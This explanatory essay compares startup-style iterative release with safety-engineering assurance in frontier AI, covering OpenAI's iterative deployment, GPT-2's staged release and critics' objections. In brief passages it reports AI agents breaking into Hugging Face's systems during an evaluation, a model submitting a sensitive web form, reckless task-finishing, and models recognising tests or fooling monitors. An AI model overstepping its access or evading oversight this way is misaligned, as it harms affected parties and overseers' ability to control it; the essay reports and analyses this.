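# Startup iteration and safety-engineering caution in AI development

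## Two traditions that met in the AI laboratories

AI companies have inherited two ways of dealing with faults in a new product. Software startups release a product early, watch how people use it and repair what breaks. Engineers of aircraft, missiles and reactors look for faults first, and must show that the machine is acceptably safe before anyone depends on it. The frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models of their time, use both approaches. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Since a run of incidents in 2026, the labs' staff, critics and executives have argued openly over which approach should take priority.

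Startup iteration, the practice of repeatedly releasing a product, measuring how people use it, and changing it, developed alongside websites. A web company keeps its product on its own servers, so an engineer can change a page in the morning, show the new version to one visitor in a hundred, compare those visitors' behavior with everyone else's, and withdraw the change by evening if it made things worse. Most faults result in a lost sale or an annoyed customer. Under these conditions, a week of real use can teach a company more than months of planning. The entrepreneur Eric Ries turned this practice into a method for building new businesses, which he called the lean startup.

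Safety engineering developed around machines whose first serious failure could kill people. In the United States it became a distinct discipline in the 1950s and 1960s, largely through the ballistic missile programs, and aviation and nuclear power developed similar practices. Safety engineers start from hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm, such as a reactor core without cooling. They trace each hazard back to the failures and human errors that could produce it, then change the design or add several independent barriers. Someone outside the design team, often a regulator, reviews the safety evidence before the aircraft carries passengers or the reactor starts up. In some industries that evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers also iterate, by building prototypes, testing parts until they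 break and studying accidents, but they try to do most of their learning in tests, before people's lives depend on the system.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. They usually alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Next, they combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters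 against harmful content. With the right tools, the model can work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human supervision. The last two stages are deployment and monitoring, though in practice the stages overlap.

A lab has to find out what such a model will do largely by trying it, because nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. A web engineer, by contrast, can find faulty code and rewrite it, and an aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a wing. The lab's trials are also imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

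A company's own staff often use a new model before outsiders get it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees use the model for real tasks, including research on the next model. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on OpenAI's safety policy, that the company's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a system only internally for its whole lifetime.

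Internal use also removes complaints from outside users, which are part of what makes iteration work for a web company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often respond with improvements when the public can see a problem; there is no comparable outside pressure when a system is used only inside the company.

Developers can also release a model to outsiders in steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options including gradual release, gated access and hosted access, which may suit different levels of risk. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can still change it or switch it off. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, it cannot recall them.

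Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, went through these steps slowly enough to make each one visible. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on February 24. In a later risk report, it said it was using the model heavily in-house for coding and data generation and had released it only to certain customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained the restriction in *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, where he judged that a general release would have given any paying customer unknown security holes in essentially all the world's software. By September Anthropic was releasing a successor in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), anyone may use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organizations have direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in those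 fields.

### What "before deployment" can mean

AI rules often require a lab to do something "before deployment". Because labs release models in stages, the phrase can mean before general release, before the first selected customers get access, or before the company's own staff start using the model. Some rules apply even earlier, during training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, uses two of these meanings. If a model reaches the level that OpenAI calls "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access,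 Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed, as a goal for the industry, that structured safety documentation be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic has placed a check before internal deployment, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on that assessment of the model's behavior.

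The labs' written policies vary on when to test models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. The law is also unclear about what counts as deployment. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

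A lab can truthfully say it tested a model before deployment if it means before public release, even if its staff had already been using the model for weeks. Some failures also happen before any release. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before public launch would not have affected that. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI set out its safeguards by phase: containment during research, tests of behavior and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection "at scale" once outsiders have access.

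### Misuse and misalignment

The harms that all these checks should prevent fall into two broad kinds, which call for different defenses.

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* classifies phishing and scams as misuse, along with censorship and surveillance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general AI systems in their operations.

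An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from this and similar cases. Misalignment does not require hostility or a secret plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* states that the model's rare but concerning failures generally involved using reckless, excessive measures to try to finish a difficult task that a user had set.

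A lab can reduce misuse by choosing its customers and blocking certain requests, which is the reasoning behind the two forms of Anthropic's September model. Vetting customers does much less against misalignment, because a well-meaning user, an employee or an automated test can set off an unintended action. Unlike a steel beam in a stress test, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Models have become more likely to make this distinction, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

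### Three questions in one dispute

The public debate mixes three questions that should be kept separate. The technical question is whether labs should learn about their systems by releasing them in steps or first establish that the risk is acceptable. The second question, about history and motive, is why the labs chose their approach. They may have absorbed the habits of Silicon Valley, needed revenue and users' data, or followed a safety argument that would hold even without the financial incentive. The third question is whether the critics' own organizations resemble the labs they criticize, since many AI safety organizations are young, depend on a few funders and prize speed.

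Early release could be the right or wrong method whether a lab adopted it for the revenue or in good faith. Similarly, a safety organization could run itself like a startup and still be right that a frontier lab should not, because a rushed research report endangers fewer people than a rushed frontier model.

Lawsuits, like essays, can mix questions about a company's motives with questions about its methods. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That allegation concerns motive, and proving it would not settle whether releasing in steps is a sound way to make AI safer.

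### The positions

The simplest position on method is "ship and correct", the view that a company should release its product and fix it in use because most faults are hard to foresee and easy to fix. Mark Zuckerberg gave this attitude its best-known slogan, "Move fast and break things", in Facebook's early years, with social software in mind.

OpenAI holds a different view, "release as a safety method", which can look the same from outside. In this view, an early release is meant to make the next system safer. OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment and expects it to reveal threats that laboratory work would miss and to give society time to adapt. The argument depends on a forecast that AI will improve through a continuous series of systems, each similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. OpenAI adds that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later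 ones.

"Assurance first" reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to produce evidence of acceptable safety before going on. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, resigned and took this position in an essay in October 2026. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Business Times article *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, and he asked for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wants new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

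Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the "one chance only" view. He argues that if alignment fails in an AI system powerful enough to overcome human resistance, no one will be able to try again. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to one that powerful. If he is right, developers cannot rely on correcting the most dangerous systems after release, and assurance has to come from a theory good enough to work on the first attempt.

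The "straight shot" is a plan for a company, and it is compatible with more than one of these views about risk. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without selling products along the way. Such a company avoids the pressure of a launch schedule, but it also gives up what it would have learned from releasing products.

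These positions overlap, as OpenAI's statements show. In the document defending iterative deployment, OpenAI also says that it stacks several defenses so that an accident would require all of them to fail. It takes this approach from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", but concedes in its guidelines for training that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, a principle in line with Robinson's position. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that their text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

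OpenAI now takes the same mixed approach to evidence. It wants fixed tests, observation of models in real use and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, because it finds the combination more convincing than any one method, according to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. A spokesperson responded to Robinson without defending trial and error, telling reporters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

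## The startup case: release early, measure and correct

The lean startup began as a remedy for commercial waste. Steve Blank, a teacher and veteran of eight technology startups, had watched founders write five-year plans about customers they had never met. They raised money, built in private for months or years, and learned only when they started selling that buyers did not want most of the product's features. In *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything*, Blank (2013) traces the mistake to treating a startup as a small version of a large company. He defines a startup as a temporary organization that searches for a business model, whereas a large company executes one.

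Blank's method, customer development, divides the search into four stages. Founders write down their guesses about who will buy, at what price and through which channel, and check them with possible customers. They then look for early orders or real use, and go back with new guesses if they find neither. They spend heavily on marketing only after this second stage succeeds, and build the departments of an ordinary company last. Two of Blank's Stanford students planned to sell robotic lawn mowers to golf courses. Over ten weeks they spoke to more than 100 customers and learned that golf courses did not value the idea, but that farmers badly wanted a machine that killed weeds without chemicals, so they built a prototype of that.

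Eric Ries learned the method in Blank's course. Blank had invested in IMVU, an online world of animated characters that Ries co-founded, on condition that the founders took the course. Ries added ideas from software engineering and from Toyota's factories. In *The Lean Startup*, Ries (2011) describes the result as a loop in which a company builds something, measures how customers respond, and learns whether to carry on or to "pivot", meaning to change strategy to test a new basic assumption. The company first builds a minimum viable product, which is whatever gets it round the loop with the least effort. This need not be a working product. Drew Houston of Dropbox, who could not yet show working file-sharing software, made a three-minute video of how it was meant to work, and his waiting list went from 5,000 to 75,000 people overnight.

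The company gains "validated learning", meaning evidence from what customers do. IMVU could not afford to make its characters walk, so its engineers let them jump instantly to wherever the user clicked. This embarrassed the founders, but customers named it among the three things they liked best, and some thought it more advanced than the walking characters in a famous commercial game. Ries concludes that a company cannot know what quality is if it does not know who its customer is.

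All of this addresses uncertainty about demand. According to *Methodology*, the official summary of The Lean Startup, a startup should ask whether a product ought to exist and can support a business, because the product can usually be built. Ries warns of four common risks in releasing a minimum product: legal trouble, competitors, damage to the brand and low morale. He does not include harm to users, an understandable omission when the product is a video or a pizza coupon. But a company that tracks sign-ups and sales will notice a dangerous product only if the danger changes what customers do.

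Blank calls it "too grandiose" to say that the method makes any single startup succeed, and claims only that it produces fewer failures across a portfolio. He bases this on what he has seen at hundreds of companies, not on a controlled comparison. The claim suits people who can afford some losses. An investor with thirty startups can write off twenty, and everyone who put money in knew that this might happen.

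### Small changes, quickly undone

The engineering half of the method is more relevant to safety. In *An Argument for Continuous Deployment*, Ries (2009) recommended updating a website as often as every twenty minutes, because engineers who make one small change at a time can immediately see which change caused a fault. IMVU made about fifty changes a day and showed new features to a small number of people first. If the company's monitoring software detected a problem, the software removed the change, alerted the team and blocked further changes until someone had found the cause.

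Ries's favorite example is a checkout button that an engineer accidentally turns white on a white page. An automated test passes because the button is in place and works, but customers cannot see it, so sales fall to zero. Only a system that monitors sales will catch the mistake.

Ries also argues that early release finds faults that laboratory testing would almost certainly miss. His blog post *Continuous deployment for mission-critical applications* (2009) gives the example of a bug that appears once in a million uses. A laboratory that runs 10,000 trials has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with several million uses a day will encounter it several times a day. Ries makes an exception for organizations with the highest standards and the money to meet them, such as the US Army, which cannot have products failing in the field and spends about two years on major certifications.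 Most startups cannot pay for that, he writes, so they test less. Not all large firms have adopted his pace, either. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) describes ten companies whose release rates ranged from 1,000 a day to one or two a year.

Facebook's motto, "Move fast and break things", reflects a similar approach. In his letter to investors before the company's 2012 stock offering, Mark Zuckerberg complained that growing companies slow down because they fear mistakes more than lost opportunities. TechRadar's *10 things Zuckerberg's letter teaches us about Facebook* quotes his explanation of the motto: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". VentureBeat treated the letter and Ries's book as two versions of one creed, but they treat faults differently. A fault stopped the team's work at IMVU, while Zuckerberg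 saw a total absence of faults as a sign that a company was probably moving too slowly.

In 2014, two years later, Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "Move fast with stable infrastructure", explaining that the time spent fixing bugs had cancelled out the gain in speed. Ries had made the same point in 2011, when he warned that defects slow the loop down, and neither man based his argument on public safety.

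### Trial and error as a source of safety

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave a deeper defense of early release in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, or trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to learn from errors and recover in better shape. He defines anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because nobody can predict most dangers and a society that prepares for all of them will spend its resources on the wrong ones.

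Wildavsky's central example is jogging. Running strains the heart, too much for some people. Yet joggers are less likely to die of heart disease than people who sit still, according to the summary of his thinking in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*. A rule against any activity that might trigger a heart attack would therefore cause more deaths. Wildavsky believed that most sources of safety also carry risks, and that people discover them by trying things.

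A ban therefore also harms people, although nobody can identify them. In one of his examples, described by Contemporary Thinkers, a site on political theorists, a regulator bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers may then turn to a substitute they know much less about. A rule that requires today's safest practice also prevents anyone from trying a safer one. Applied strictly, a demand for "trial without error" would forbid anything new, since nobody can be certain how it will turn out.

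Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated April 1, 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He did not think the accident refuted his thesis that avoiding all risk is the highest risk of all, because accidents show that risk is a part of life.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, turned the argument into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they arise, through courts, competition and changing habits.

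The precautionary principle favors precaution over trial and error. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This version permits early action but doesn't ban anything. A group of scientists and activists proposed a stronger version in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Wildavsky's objection is strong against the Wingspread version but much weaker against the Rio text.

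The two camps also agree more about catastrophe than their slogans suggest. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accept that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system, people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. Thierer likewise allows precaution against threats that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The camps disagree largely about who decides, before anyone has tried a technology, whether society could survive its worst failure and learn from it. Wildavsky feared that officials would classify everything as dangerous. It is just as possible to classify a dangerous technology as safe, and a developer with a product to sell has a reason to do so.

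### A staged release in numbers

A hypothetical example shows why releasing software in stages can be better than releasing it to everyone at once or delaying it. A company with 100 million users has a new version of its software. The version has a 5% chance of containing a defect that would cost each exposed user $2. Holding it back from everyone costs $1 million a week.

The expected harm is the chance of a defect, times the loss per user, times the number of users exposed. If everyone gets the new version at once, the expected harm is 0.05 × $2 × 100 million, or $10 million. If only 1% of users get it first, it is $100,000, but the other 99% have to wait for the new version, which is also a loss. The table assumes that any defect shows up in the first group and that the company then repairs it at no cost.

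| Policy | Expected harm | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| Test in-house for a week and find every defect | none | $1 million | $1 million |
| Test in-house for a week and find half of all defects | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Release to 1% for a day, then to everyone | $100,000 | about $141,000 | about $241,000 |
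| Release to 1% for a week, then to everyone | $100,000 | $990,000 | $1.09 million |

The one-day trial costs about a quarter as much as a week of perfect in-house testing. Most of the benefit comes from finding defects quickly. If the defect takes a week to appear, a staged release no longer has an advantage over perfect testing, but it is still much better than testing that misses half the defects.

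### The conditions behind the arithmetic

The example works because the harm is bounded, the company sees it quickly and can undo it, and the people who bear it agreed to the risk. Any of these conditions can fail for a real product.

In the example, the worst outcome for the first group is a loss of $2 million, because damage is proportional to the number of users. A one-in-100,000 chance that a single copy, in anyone's hands, causes $1 trillion of damage would add $10 million to the expected harm, and shrinking the first group would not reduce it. Wildavsky would object that anyone can block anything by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He would be right that a made-up number proves nothing, but an assumed limit on the damage proves nothing either. The company needs a reason to believe in the limit, such as the fact that a photo-sharing page cannot reach a power station.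 Even a correct estimate of expected harm is a poor guide when a loss would end all further trials.

Companies can easily overestimate how quickly they will detect defects. The one-day trial beats perfect in-house testing only if it misses fewer than about one defect in thirteen. A defect that affects one user in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first million users, and will then affect about a hundred people when everyone has the product. Other harms develop slowly. Americans burned leaded gasoline in their cars for some seventy years before the United States banned it for road use in 1996. A company is in the worst position when its product harms people while raising sales, because its measurements will look like success.

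A company can restore yesterday's code and refund $2, but it cannot recall private data that strangers have already copied. Ries describes a sixteen-year-old who called IMVU to complain that a new release had ruined her birthday party, and a later release could not fix that. A software engineer who blogs as mcfunley also warns, in *You Can't Have a Rollback Button*, that developers who wrongly believe they can quickly reverse their mistakes will take more foolish risks. He argues from experience and gives no measurements, but the effect is plausible, and such risk-taking would raise the 5% in the example.

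Consent is the hardest of the four to satisfy. Ries's early adopters come closest to giving it, since they seek out unfinished products and prefer what he calls an "80 percent solution". An ordinary visitor in the first 1% has usually agreed to nothing beyond the terms of service. Ries writes that IMVU was more likely to run experiments on its customers than to cater to their whims. Some of the people at risk are not customers, and they gain nothing from the trial and cannot leave it. Examples include a pedestrian near a new kind of car and someone whose details are in a friend's address book.

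Defenders of early release can answer that society already has ways to protect outsiders. If the law makes a company pay for harming them, the company has a reason to take their losses into account. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to compensate them, and it gives insurers a reason to refuse reckless clients. If a trial affects a known group, the company can ask its members for permission. This is a good answer for ordinary accidents, and it lets trials continue without a regulator approving each one.

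Liability becomes a weaker safeguard as the possible harm grows. A company worth $50 million that risks causing $1 billion of damage to others can lose at most a twentieth of that amount, so even under strict liability it would not bear most of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance would cover the rest only if an insurer were willing to sell the policy, and insurers set their prices from past claims, which do not exist for a new technology. Victims must also prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when the loss is small, delayed or spread over millions of people.

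Finally, permission means little unless people can refuse. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette opens *Risk and Rationality* (1991) with cases where American officials left residents out of such decisions. In Michigan, people scattered nails on the roads to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle nearby. In New Jersey, citizens excluded from discussions about a hazardous waste site took public officials hostage.

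## The AI laboratories' case: release as a safety method

Ries released early to learn what customers would buy, whereas OpenAI first released a language model in steps to learn what harm people might do with it.

OpenAI's GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), the company announced that it would withhold the full version, the training data and the training code, and release only a much smaller model. It feared that people would use the large one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

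### GPT-2 in four sizes

In May 2019 OpenAI named its policy "staged release" and published a second model, about a quarter of the full size. It published a third model, half the full size, in August, and released the full model nine months after the first announcement. Between releases the company looked for misuse and shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had adopted a similar approach for its own models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, joined the discussion about when to publish text generators.

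The outside researchers produced most of the findings. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing. The second model scored 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final gain made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist positions and found that it could then generate propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but said it could not be aware of every threat.

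These partners could study the full model before the public had it, so most of what they learned did not depend on public release. The main evidence that public use added was a lack of visible abuse. That is weak evidence, because anyone with the weights could run the model on a private computer, where OpenAI could not watch. If something went wrong, the company could withhold the next larger version, but it could not recall the one it had already released.

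Many academics thought in 2019 that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The magazine The Gradient published a more careful objection, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. It distinguishes technologies that destroy, such as chemical weapons, from those that deceive, such as faked photographs, and argues that only certain dangerous technologies call for suppression. On this view, withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and held back research.

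### From experiment to doctrine

OpenAI avoided the recall problem with its next models by hosting them itself. In June 2020 it began offering them through an API, an interface to which outside developers send requests. This let OpenAI see how customers used a model and cut off those who abused it. After two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

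In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the world would cope better with a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than with a sudden one. It defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI hoped to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios by releasing weaker systems first and learning from them. It is disputed whether small steps can remove the last irreversible one.

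Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) described how the company would test a system and consult outside experts, release it with safeguards to a steadily growing group of people, and improve it as it learned from their use. OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before public release, and wrote that later systems might need longer. That December, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the first version of its Preparedness Framework grew out of its experience with iterative deployment.

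*How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, added a theory of why the method should work. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AI to jump from toy problems to changing the world, in which case a developer could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It gave its caution over GPT-2 as an example of this thinking. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with a developer learning how to handle each one from the one before. The company had already described AGI as a point on a continuum in 2023.

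### The argument step by step

Put together, the documents make this argument:

1. AI improves through a continuous series of systems, so lessons from one carry over to the next.
2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use and abuse a system.
3. Society needs time, and direct experience of AI, to adapt.
4. Therefore the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

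The second premise has the best support. OpenAI's experience with its API fits it, as does Ries's point about bugs too rare to appear in a laboratory. But the premise shows only that laboratory tests are incomplete. A lab can learn from selected outsiders, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so it needs a further reason to open a system to everyone.

On the third premise, OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and lets governments write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. This argument has merit, because legislators find it hard to regulate something that nobody outside a laboratory has used. But a release can also speed up the technology to which society is trying to adapt. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT's launch a "starting gun" that set off a large increase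 in use, interest and spending on language models. A release like that gives society an earlier warning but less time to act on it. OpenAI had itself listed the acceleration of an unsafe race among the possible downsides of deployment.

The conclusion also assumes that people can recover from whatever goes wrong with the current system and that the lab can apply the lesson before it builds the next one. Neither assumption appears in the list.

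The first premise is partly under a lab's control. Greg Brockman suggested in April 2023 that a developer could release successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single training run (quoted in Willison, 2023). Users would then get many small improvements instead of the occasional large ones OpenAI had given them before. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likewise told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. Brockman's proposal would partly resolve that doubt, as long as the company did not use much stronger models internally in the meantime.

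### Smooth progress and sudden failure

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, and he does not expect AI to jump straight from nearly useless to self-improving. He disputes the assumption that there will be no "phase changes", points where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. Such changes can come suddenly even when progress is gradual, and he thinks several OpenAI systems may already have caused them, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

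He believes the most important phase changes are still to come. As systems become more capable, the methods for keeping them safe may fail just when a failure would do the most damage. He also warns that if AI advances exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before responding will be too late. The company could then infer little about the next release from the mild consequences of past ones.

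This worry also applies to OpenAI's layered safeguards. If four safeguards each miss a dangerous action one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. If a single skill gets a model past all of them, all four will still miss the action one time in ten. Mowshowitz expects something closer to the second case with very capable systems, since a model that can fool its safety tests can probably fool its monitors too. He still recommends layering safeguards, which he thinks will help with misuse and less deliberate failures.

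Mowshowitz identifies two further assumptions that OpenAI leaves unstated. The first is that AI will remain a tool under human direction. He considers this possible in theory but nearly impossible under competition, because companies will remove people from any task they slow down. The second is that ordinary economic life, with its property rights and human workers, will survive the changes AI brings. If either assumption fails, people could lose control even if a lab corrects every fault that users report.

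MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view, not necessarily the whole institute's, points out that forecasters call progress "continuous" when each new result fits the trend in earlier data. Such a trend can be predictable and still very steep. In the document where it took comfort from continuity, OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and the resulting world to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. In 2023 it had also predicted that the final stages of the transition would be fast.

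The pace of releases matters because learning from each model takes time. If a lab releases a new model every three months but needs six months to find and fix a fault, it will always be repairing a model two generations old. Some lessons may not carry over to later models at all. As MIRI notes, OpenAI announced in 2023 that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they depend on people's ability to supervise the AI.

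OpenAI's 2025 document contains part of an answer. In it, OpenAI warned against assuming that current training methods produce "alignment by default", and planned to look for dangerous behavior in secure settings before it caused harm in the world. OpenAI also hoped to use more intelligent models to help align their successors, though it acknowledged that this was unproven. These are reasonable precautions against a phase change, but they rely on laboratory evidence, whose limits were among OpenAI's reasons for releasing its models.

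### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected in March 2025 to the company's account of its history. He had taken part in the discussions about how to release GPT-2. According to Nolan, he wrote that its release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He added that no part of the decision was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

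The documents from 2019 support him on the motive. OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. They support him less fully on the method, because OpenAI seems to have developed iterative deployment partly as it went along. In February the company released one small model and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. The phrase "staged release" first appeared in the May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

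Brundage cared about the history because readers might draw a rule from it. If they judge that GPT-2's release was too cautious, anyone who wants to delay a later model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company will keep releasing models. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

A harmless outcome does not show that caution was a mistake. Suppose a delay costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. Even if the chance is 2%, the delay will prevent nothing 49 times out of 50, so a company that judged such delays by their results would soon stop making them.

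Even so, OpenAI never stated the rule that Brundage feared. It wrote in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, which suggests the opposite. His complaint is about emphasis, and about what employees under pressure to launch might take from it. The MIRI response goes further and argues that a developer that thinks its product could cause human extinction bears the whole burden of showing that it will not.

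OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Mowshowitz quotes the disputed passage as describing caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, but OpenAI's page now has "outsized caution" and also says that the company "initially" did not release GPT-2. If Mowshowitz quoted an older version, OpenAI softened the wording but kept the explanation that Brundage had disputed.

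### Who decides when to stop

Mowshowitz considers iterative deployment a great method only if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI has always accepted that such a point may come. In 2023 it promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits, but it didn't specify what evidence would persuade it. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to an oil company promising to behave well once climate change becomes a crisis. The concern is that self-interest will lead such a company to wait for a final proof that never comes.

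In 2025, OpenAI became more specific about what it would do if a model's risks became unacceptable. It might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model itself. Its Preparedness Framework also set capability levels against which it could measure models. OpenAI explained that, under the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company thus gathers and interprets the evidence, decides whether to release the model, and earns the revenue from a release.

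The same update strengthened Brundage's concern. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk, might release a model it judged to pose a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company could argue that withholding a model protects nobody when an equally dangerous one is already available. But OpenAI learns nothing from a rival's release about whether its own safeguards work, and if every lab adopted this exception, the least careful lab would set the standard for all.

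OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It treats a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. But OpenAI still believes it can deal with many risks of manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, better by monitoring a released system than by testing the model beforehand.

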